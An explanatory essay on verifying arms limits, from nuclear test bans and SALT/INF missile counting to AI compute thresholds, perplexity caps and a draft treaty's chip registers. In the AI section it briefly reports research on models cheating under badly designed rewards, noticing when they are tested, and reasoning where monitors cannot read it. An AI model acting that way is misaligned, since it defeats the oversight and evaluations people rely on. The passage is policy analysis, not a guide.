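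The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states that had nuclear power or research reactors in the 1990s ratify it, and nine of these are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying that this put it on the same footing as the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. The rule was meant to include every state that could build a bomb, but it also lets any one of the 44 block the treaty and its inspections.

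States that have signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must still avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, and in 2016 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly said that a test explosion would do so. Russia has withdrawn its ratification but not its signature. Signatories are therefore legally bound not to test, but there is no way to inspect a tunnel to check that they comply.

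The line against large test explosions has held well. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and then declared moratoria, and North Korea is the only state known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion in this century. The other nuclear powers have kept to a treaty that several of them will not ratify. Joint restraint was easier because a test explosion is easy to recognise, but restraint also suited the states that practised it. The United States, for example, had already carried out more than a thousand tests and can maintain its warheads without more, while a new round would help China, which has conducted only 45, to catch up.

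### Satellites

In April 2022 the United States applied the same idea to space when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". A direct-ascent missile flies up from the ground, sea or air and hits a satellite without first going into orbit. In November 2021 Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. A Chinese test in 2007 had left more than 3,000. The fragments can endanger other satellites for years.

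With the pledge, the United States tried to create a norm by going first. It bound only itself and threatened nobody, so the pledge is not a red line in the strict sense. Dozens of other governments have made the same promise, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to do so. Russia and China voted against, and India, which had destroyed a satellite in a test in 2019, abstained.

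Destroying a satellite is close to an ideal trigger. The satellite is either in one piece or it isn't, radars in several countries can track the fragments, and a country can't hide the destruction as it might hide a nuclear test in a sealed tunnel. Like a ban on missile flight tests, a ban on destroying satellites forbids an event instead of a stock of weapons.

The pledge leaves most anti-satellite capability unrestricted. A state that keeps it can build and deploy anti-satellite missiles, and can fire one at an empty point in space or past a satellite to see whether it would have hit. It can also keep testing missile defences, and it learns something about hitting satellites each time it tests an interceptor against a missile. In 2008 an American warship destroyed a failing spy satellite with a modified SM-3, an interceptor designed to shoot down ballistic missiles. The pledge does not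 cover other kinds of anti-satellite weapon, such as lasers, jammers and satellites that manoeuvre close to their targets. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to be placed in orbit for use against satellites. The pledge would not cover that either, but Russia would break the 1963 ban if it tested the weapon by exploding it in space.

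## Counting missiles by type and by flight test

Neither superpower would give up its long-range missiles, so a ban like the one on test explosions was not possible. Negotiators instead had to limit the missiles' size, their range and the number of warheads on each, and satellites cannot measure any of these directly. A satellite can photograph a silo, but the lid hides the missile and the nose cone hides the warheads. In 1972 the two governments tried to limit size by restricting "heavy" missiles, but they did not define the word, and the Soviet Union soon fielded a missile that the limit did not cover.

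### What counted as "heavy"

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), a product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Either side could still gain by putting bigger missiles in its old silos, so the agreement also barred converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Americans mainly wanted to keep the SS-9, a very large Soviet missile, out of silos built for the smaller SS-11.

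The Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of "heavy", so on the day of the signing the American delegation read out its own. The United States would regard an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the SS-11, which had a volume of roughly 70 cubic metres.

The two sides agreed that the dimensions of a silo could grow by no more than 10–15%, which still allowed a much larger increase in volume. A silo that is 15% wider has 1.15², or 1.32, times the volume, and 1.52 times if it is also 15% deeper. In one session recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger had accepted a sentence under which silo size "will not be increased", but the final text ruled out only a significant increase.

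In April 1973 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19, which it later put in rebuilt SS-11 silos. The SS-19 weighed about 105 tonnes at launch, compared with about 50 for the SS-11. Its throw-weight, the combined weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them, was 4,350 kilograms, compared with 1,200 for the SS-11, according to figures Moscow declared in 1991. American analysts needed time to work out the SS-19's volume, and Washington did not complain until early 1975. The State Department acknowledged that the missile's size did not violate the agreement.

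At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1979, Sidney Graybeal, who had handled such complaints as the American member of a joint compliance commission, said that the Soviets had known in 1972 how big the SS-19 would be and were never going to accept a definition that excluded it. The limit on silos kept out the SS-9, but "no one should have dreamed" that it would stop the SS-19. He also warned the senators that "silence does not mean agreement". The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical 1978 study, also linked the agreement's vague terms to Soviet weapons then in development.

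By Graybeal's account, nobody tricked the Americans. They announced a limit that the Soviets had just refused, and they did not say what would happen if a Soviet missile exceeded it. The red line was also imprecise, since "significantly greater" could mean 10% or 50%.

The next agreement, SALT II, defined an ICBM as heavy if its launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM in service when the treaty was signed. That was the SS-19, the missile that had defeated the earlier American definition. The two sides still didn't agree on its weight. The United States said it would use limits of 90,000 kilograms for launch-weight and 3,600 kilograms for throw-weight for its own new missile, and the Soviets did not comment. Senator John Glenn complained that his country was going down "the same track a second time".

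### From one test to every silo

Limiting warheads was harder. In 1970 the United States began fielding missiles with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile hit several targets. The Soviet Union first flight-tested them in 1973 and fielded them a year or two later. After the engines burn out, a device on top of the missile manoeuvres in space and releases the warheads one at a time on different paths. Engineers have to test this in flight, and they can't hide the test because the missile travels thousands of kilometres and the other side's radars can count the objects that come down. The missile also radios measurements, known as telemetry, to its engineers, and foreign listening posts can record the signals.

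The text of SALT II, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), sets rules for counting hidden warheads from these visible tests. If a type of missile had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the type had also flown with one. If one launcher had fired or held such a missile, every launcher of that type counted too, apart from those used for testing and training. Each side then only had to photograph the other's silos, sort them by type and add them up. The treaty allowed 820 launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs, 1,200 when submarine missiles were included, and 1,320 when bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles were added.

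Tests also set the limit on warheads for each type of missile. Neither side could fly or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than that type had carried in a test by 1 May 1979, which meant ten for the Soviet SS-18 and six for the SS-19. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven but carried three in service, and the United States promised to keep it at three. The treaty also limited the number of release manoeuvres in a test, whether or not a warhead came off, so that a crew could not practise releasing fourteen warheads while dropping only ten.

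President Carter raised another problem with Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko in September 1977. A state could test a new missile with one warhead and later fit it with multiple warheads that it had already tested on another missile. Gromyko found it strange that the Americans could not tell the single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions apart. "Since when was the U.S. a technically underdeveloped country?" he asked, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

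SALT II partly solved this by allowing each side only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. On existing ICBMs that carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead also had to make up at least half the throw-weight. A missile that could carry 1,000 kilograms needed a warhead of at least 500, which left no room for a second one of the same weight once the aiming device was counted. A state therefore could not fly a big missile with one small warhead and keep the spare capacity for more warheads later.

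### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule caused a dispute over two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Their 180 silos were all of the type that the Americans associated with the SS-19, but some held SS-11s, which did not carry MIRVs. In the autumn of 1976, Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that there was "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators had agreed to count every other launcher of the relevant types but wanted these two fields treated as a special case, saying that more than half of the silos held missiles without MIRVs.

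Missiles in the two fields could have struck 1,080 separate targets if the silos held SS-19s, compared with 180 if they held SS-11s. To accept the exception, Washington would have had to take Moscow's word about which missile each silo held and trust Soviet crews not to swap the missiles later.

When Carter insisted on counting all 180, Gromyko called the problem "artificially contrived" and said that American satellites could see the difference between the two kinds of launcher. He still gave way, describing the decision as "quite painful" and linking it to an American assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. If the Soviet description of the fields was true, at least 91 of the 820 permitted launchers, about 11%, were silos without MIRVs.

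This overcounting gave each side a reason to make its weapons easy to tell apart, since a state that built lookalike silos used up its own allowance. SALT II also required any launcher built or substantially altered after the treaty took effect to show from the outside whether it was for missiles with MIRVs. An unclear silo therefore counts against its owner under a type rule, whereas an unclear reading under a numerical limit helps the side that may have cheated.

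The same concern affected American practice. During building work, the United States had been covering Minuteman silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which it said were only there to keep out the weather. The Soviet Union objected that the shelters blocked its satellites' view. In November 1978 it added that they made it even harder to tell silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III. The United States cut the size of the shelters by nearly half, then stopped using them in May 1979. It had itself complained in 1977 about a net over a Soviet test silo, and the Soviets later removed the net.

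### Aircraft that look alike

Bombers raised the same problem. The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev tankers, which refuelled other aircraft but shared an airframe with a heavy bomber. Under SALT II they would have counted as bombers unless they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites that showed the aircraft could not do a bomber's job. Different paint would not have qualified, but the lack of a working bomb bay might have. The Soviet Union would have had six months from the treaty's entry into force to alter the tankers.

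A weaker standard applied to heavy bombers already in service, such as the American B-52. These counted as heavy bombers whether or not they carried cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres, so the standard only had to distinguish those that did from those that did not. Any visible difference was enough, even one unrelated to carrying missiles. The US Air Force therefore added a rounded fairing where the wing met the fuselage on the B-52s it equipped with cruise missiles.

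The negotiators made an exception for the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter that closely resembled the Tupolev-95 bomber. The two sides agreed to name it as a different type. Naming it was more precise than any general test, but it worked only because both sides already knew the aircraft and its purpose.

### Where one type ends

A type rule depends on agreement about which missiles belong to the same type. SALT II treated an ICBM as new if it differed from existing missiles in the number of stages or the kind of propellant, or if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5%. The negotiators had replaced a number with a category, but they defined that category partly by another numerical limit.

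The Soviet Union declared the SS-24 as the one new type it was allowed and then began testing the SS-25, which it called a permitted improvement of an older missile, the SS-13. The United States said that the SS-25's throw-weight differed from the SS-13's by more than the permitted 5%. Outsiders had to work out throw-weight partly from telemetry, which the Soviets were increasingly encrypting. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, so the two sides could also disagree about how much encryption was too much.

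Neither side ratified SALT II. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, both kept to its terms until 1986, when Reagan abandoned it, citing the SS-25, the encryption and an excess of Soviet launchers. His administration had also opposed the treaty on other grounds, so the type rules may have contributed little to its end.

A different complaint was that SALT II counted launchers instead of missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* described a Soviet exercise in which crews moved the equipment needed to reload a group of SS-18 silos. The treaty banned systems for rapid reloading, but spare missiles in a warehouse did not count towards the totals. The negotiators counted silos because silos are harder to hide than missiles.

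The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, kept the rule that a new missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads with which it had flown. It also set a minimum for new types with one warhead, according to the treaty text reproduced by the human rights organization Equipo Nizkor. The minimum was 40% of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle flown on it, rounded down. If the throw-weight was 1,000 kilograms and the re-entry vehicle weighed 150, the result was 2.67, so the missile counted as carrying at least two warheads even if it had only flown with one. START I also let inspectors check missiles on the ground, which SALT II had not.

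### A ban at zero

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further than the SALT agreements by eliminating all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had planned to keep 100 warheads each on the longer-range missiles of this class, with the Soviet ones in Asia and the American ones in the United States. In July 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to give up this remainder.

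If the INF Treaty had permitted some SS-20s, an American satellite photograph of one in a Soviet forest would not have proved a violation, since the missile might have been one of those allowed. The Americans would have had to find and count all the others. Because the treaty banned every SS-20, a single one was a violation once the three years allowed for elimination had passed. The treaty also banned producing or flight-testing such missiles, so neither side could use a production line or training programme to hide a secret stock.

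The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) kept the type rules. If a launcher had held or fired a banned missile, all launchers of that type were banned. The longest stage of a dismantled missile counted as a complete missile, as did a launch canister unless its owner proved it was empty. The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* summary on the Atomic Archive website reports that 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems were eliminated, and lists five types of on-site inspection.

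Even a limit of zero required inspectors, because a permitted missile could resemble a banned one. The SS-25, a permitted ICBM, had a first stage resembling that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore monitored the gate of the factory in Votkinsk where the Soviets assembled both missiles, and used X-ray equipment to check what left.

### How far can it fly?

The INF Treaty's total ban covered missiles with ranges between two numerical limits. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test. For a new cruise missile, a pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead, the range was the distance it could fly in its normal flight mode before running out of fuel.

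A state could take advantage of the first rule at the upper end. In 2012 Russia flew its RS-26 ballistic missile about 5,800 kilometres, which made it an ICBM and put it outside the INF Treaty, then tested it over about 2,000 kilometres. The rule for cruise missiles avoided this problem but created another, because an observer can measure how far a cruise missile flew but not how much fuel it had left.

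The treaty did not limit missiles meant for ships and aircraft, which their builders often want to test from land. It therefore let a state fire such a missile to any distance from a fixed launcher on land, provided that the state used the launcher only for tests and made it distinguishable from launchers for ground-based missiles. This exception depended on where the state intended to base the missile, and outsiders could not observe that intention.

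Gromyko had warned Carter in 1977 that a cruise missile tested only from the air could go into mass production at a moment's notice for use from land or sea. Carter acknowledged that the United States had already tested one missile from the ground, the sea and the air.

### The 9M729

American officials told Congress in 2011 that they were concerned about a Russian cruise missile, and raised the concern with Moscow in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the State Department found Russia in violation of the treaty every year from 2014. The United States did not publish the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, until late 2017.

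*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018) described how Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. A foreign observer could mistake the long flight for a test of a naval missile and the short flight for a test of a permitted short-range one. Together the flights gave Russia a missile that could launch from a truck and reach the forbidden range. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggested that this way of testing partly explained why the Obama administration had not produced conclusive evidence.

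The charge depended on showing that the same missile had made both kinds of flight. That was difficult because Novator, which built it, was developing similar missiles at the same time, and the United States could not publish its evidence without helping Russia learn how it had detected the tests. Coats said Russian officials kept asking for such information. They did not acknowledge the missile until Washington named it, and they refused to answer questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

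According to the Arms Control Association, Russia in turn said that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could fire banned cruise missiles and that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty's dispute commission met in November 2016 for the first time in thirteen years but settled neither side's complaint.

On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry showed the 9M729's container and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés. TASS's *Russia's new missile does not violate INF Treaty* reported that Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres. The older 9M728 could reach 490. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, wrote in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) that the ministry's diagram showed virtually the same engine and fuel tank in both missiles. The Russians attributed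 the new missile's extra 53 centimetres to a larger warhead and a different guidance system. TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers* reported that they had also built a new launcher, which carried four missiles instead of two.

American officials did not attend the briefing. The US embassy told TASS that Russia had controlled it and could have altered any technical detail. This was a fair objection, because a container and a diagram reveal little about how much fuel a missile holds. A demonstration flight of 480 kilometres would not have shown that the missile was unable to go further. Russia could have offered to let inspectors measure the fuel tank and engine, but they would still have needed to know that the missile was the type that had been tested.

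The United States gave its NATO allies classified briefings, and all of them supported the charge. It withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019. By then Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile, so the allies' agreement came too late to stop the deployment, and withdrawing as punishment also freed Russia from the treaty. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using the same family of launcher that Russia had complained about. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia was firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they were right, the stated range of 480 kilometres was false, though Ukraine is not a neutral source and Russia could have modified the missile since 2019.

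### When a test can be split

A limit based on flight tests works only if designers can't test the forbidden capability in parts that each look permitted. MIRVs meet this condition because a mechanism that releases ten warheads on different paths has to be tested as a whole, and that test shows an observer the capability being limited. A cruise missile flies much the same way whether it was launched from a truck or a fixed stand, so its designers can test the launch and the long flight separately, and neither test looks like a violation.

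The side running the tests can also stop just short of a limit, fly a missile once past the upper limit to move it into another category, or encrypt the signals. The ranges Russia gave for its missiles, 480 and 490 kilometres, were just below the treaty's 500-kilometre limit, much as the yields of Soviet underground tests had clustered near the 150-kiloton limit. The American Precision Strike Missile also had an original design maximum of 499 kilometres. In October 2021, after the treaty had ended, the US Army tested it beyond that distance.

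Russia later used the type rule against the United States. The American army had fired the Precision Strike Missile from HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. In its August 2025 statement ending its own moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, Russia argued that the old treaty would now ban all HIMARS launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The argument had no legal force because the treaty no longer existed, but it was roughly right about how the rule would have worked. One test could have led to a ban on every launcher of that type, including those that had only ever fired short-range rockets.

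### Limits in 2026

New START, which took effect in 2011, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It counted the warheads actually on each deployed missile, replacing the practice of assigning a number to each missile type. This was more accurate than the SALT II method, but it depended on inspectors having access to the missiles so they could open a nose cone and check. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023.

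The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, with no successor in place. Each Minuteman III now carries one warhead but can carry three, and a missile with one looks the same from orbit as a missile with three.

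## Limits on AI training compute and undeclared computing sites

A state that builds a missile knows how many warheads it carries, but an AI developer can't confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and may discover some abilities only after months of use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in California. It limits computing for this reason, although Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability.

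Capability also combines many quantities. A model may program better than most professionals and still plan a laboratory experiment badly. Its score on any test depends on the tools it has, the time it gets and the skill of the testers, so two competent teams can get different results from the same model. A developer has little reason to test thoroughly if a high score would hurt it. A red line drawn at a score would have every weakness of a line drawn at 70 decibels, and it would take effect only after a dangerous model existed.

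Lawmakers therefore turned to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A developer can estimate it in advance from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Ten thousand of them running at half that speed for 100 days would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations. For years, models trained with more compute were generally more capable, so the count served as a rough stand-in for capability. A high threshold also rarely affects universities, hobbyists and small companies, since few of them can afford so many chips.

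### What happens at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. If the argument fails, it has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

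California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning along with the original training. It covers any developer that has trained a model above that threshold or started to. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Some duties begin only when a developer releases a model. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and applies from January 2027.

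None of these laws forbids anyone to exceed the compute threshold, so none draws a red line there. The threshold determines who has duties, and the offence is failing to meet them, for example by not notifying the Commission or not publishing a plan. This simplifies enforcement in one way, because a regulator can easily tell whether a notification arrived. But if none arrives, the regulator still has to work out whether the developer owed one, and usually only the developer knows how many operations it used.

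### A number that ages

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, added that some had used considerably less and that people generally overestimated the figures, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

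One careful outside estimate shows how this happened. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he revised his assumptions about their size and number format in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce different counts depending on the format. The draft treaty uses the raw count or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. American seismologists in the 1980s had a similar problem when they estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests without knowing the rock at the test sites, although here an honest mistake would mean accusing a developer that had stayed below the limit.

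A larger difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, so a fixed limit allows more capable models over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. The table gives the time until that capability needs fewer operations than each of three limits, including two from their draft treaty.

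| Limit (operations) | At a threefold gain each year | At a sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (European Union) | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty, ban) | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 10²² (draft treaty, monitoring) | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |

At the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower the limit by about 14% every month to keep it at the same capability. These rates are averages of past progress, and future progress may slow down or come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind modern language models cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

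Kaplan expects the gap to grow. He thinks that as AI speeds up research, a developer could stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Compute still matters a great deal, but much of it goes into experiments, generating data and other work outside the final run. *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, adds that operations do not all contribute equally to capability, so it matters which ones are counted. It concludes that compute is an increasingly unreliable proxy but keeps advantages that many alternatives lack. Early in 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that laws were relying on ever-larger initial training just as companies turned to models that reason for longer when answering.

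Lowering the limit would help for a while. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers, which McCandlish says would probably cover more of Anthropic's models than its competitors'. He also said that the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, because they relied only on a limit of 10²⁶.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that a limit of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported his point that this was about a hundred times below the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later makes 10²⁷ a poor guide to at least one leading developer. But the burden he described is real, and it would grow with each reduction in the limit.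 By the sixfold estimate, a limit of 10²⁵ would also be as outdated in only about fifteen months as 10²⁶ is now.

### Limiting perplexity instead

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use it to compare their models. Each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

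During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Its "loss", which is lower for better models, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

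Perplexity has advantages over compute. It is a single number that reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, and it does not max out as benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and learns from rewards. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it.

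His main evidence, according to 机器之心, comes from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, and o3's was 0.902. However, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a combined index of capability tests, because o1 and o3 had far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3.

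Developers could also game the measure easily. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company could change the end of pretraining to make its loss look worse and recover the lost ability later. Kaplan further argues that a cap would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's own audits of four recent models, those with larger base models misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 to 2.67. Kaplan admits this evidence is preliminary, because the largest model was also the best at noticing tests. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that models with stronger pretraining do more of their reasoning where monitors can't read it.

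Even without cheating, two companies' figures are hard to compare. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that scores change with the test data and with how a model splits text into fragments. OpenAI reported a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reported 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but they measured on different texts, so the gap doesn't show which model is better.

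A cap on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies, a cap would at best roughly halve the pace. Perplexity may be a better quantity to cap than compute, but it is also continuous, and each company measures its own models.

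### From operations to places

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty also starts with numbers. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply four rules to training:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any training run above 10²² operations needs approval beforehand and monitoring by inspectors.
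- Smaller runs need no permission.

The ban is strict enough that in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, was already above the limit, as were between 50 and 100 other models. Anyone can download many of those models and nobody can recall them, so further training has its own, lower limit. Scher and colleagues put the ban below the current frontier partly to leave room for better algorithms. In an emergency, a technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless it was approved by a council on which the United States and China each have a veto.

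The draft justifies its numerical limits by citing the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, on the grounds that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. But that cap led to years of argument over measurements, until the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's scientists into their test sites. The AI draft would let inspectors in from the start, and its most promising red line depends on where chips are, so it doesn't require counting operations from outside.

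Under Article V, any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a facility that the government has declared. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register listing each cluster's location, chip types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, much as the INF Treaty counted an empty missile canister as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise.

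If inspectors found fifty H100s in an unlisted warehouse, the cluster would be a breach because it was missing from the register. They would not have to establish what the chips had computed, for how long, or in which number format. The draft also obliges governments to give inspectors timely access, so turning them away would be a breach too. A government cannot commit either breach gradually, whereas a developer can gradually exceed 10²⁴ operations.

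The draft also puts the burden of proof on the owner of the chips. Inspectors at declared sites could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that it gives the same result. If these methods could not show that the chips were doing only permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. Any unauthorised development above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. A government that trained a forbidden model could therefore not excuse it by claiming a peaceful purpose, whereas Khrushchev could argue in 1962 that his missiles in Cuba were defensive.

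Under Article XII, on "protective actions", enforcement would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the work. If a government persisted in breaking the agreement, others might disable its chips, which would be easier if the chips were in known places. The draft presents this as an advantage, because the expectation of losing the chips should deter a violation. But a government that declares its data centres also gives its rivals a list of targets, so one that does not trust the others has a reason to keep some chips off the register even if it has no forbidden project.

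### What nuclear inspectors learned

The treaty's rule about declared sites resembles nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to bombs. The agency also uses a threshold, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their visits so that they would notice if that much went missing.

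This works well in a small laboratory, but in a large plant ordinary measurement errors can exceed one significant quantity (8 kilograms) of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error on that flow would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there need cameras, seals and sensors as well as accurate scales.

Undeclared material is simpler to judge. A state under full safeguards must declare all its nuclear material, so any amount of enriched uranium in a building that should have none needs an explanation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at Tuwaitha, a site where the IAEA had been checking declared material. In response, the agency obtained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. In states that accept a 1997 agreement, for example,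 it can visit more places at short notice. It also uses cloth swabs, which can pick up microscopic particles from a surface.

A swab can also raise a false alarm. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had come in on second-hand equipment, and the IAEA later found that this was largely consistent with the evidence. Governments can disagree about when a site becomes undeclared. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed an enrichment plant that Iran was building under a mountain at Fordow. Iran replied that it had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA said Iran should have reported the plant as soon as it decided to build it. The draft AI treaty would leave room for the same argument over a half-built data centre with no chips in it.

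In 1992 the IAEA's analysis of North Korea's plutonium did not match the country's declaration. The agency asked to see two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it stayed in the treaty and froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA seals and cameras.

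That deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations of a secret enrichment programme. In December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December. No one had to measure anything to detect the breach. Every government knew what had happened and knew that the others knew. The IAEA reported the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The United States was about to invade Iraq, China did not want to punish its neighbour, and North Korean artillery could hit Seoul. The clear trigger made the breach obvious, but governments still did not want to accept the consequences of responding.

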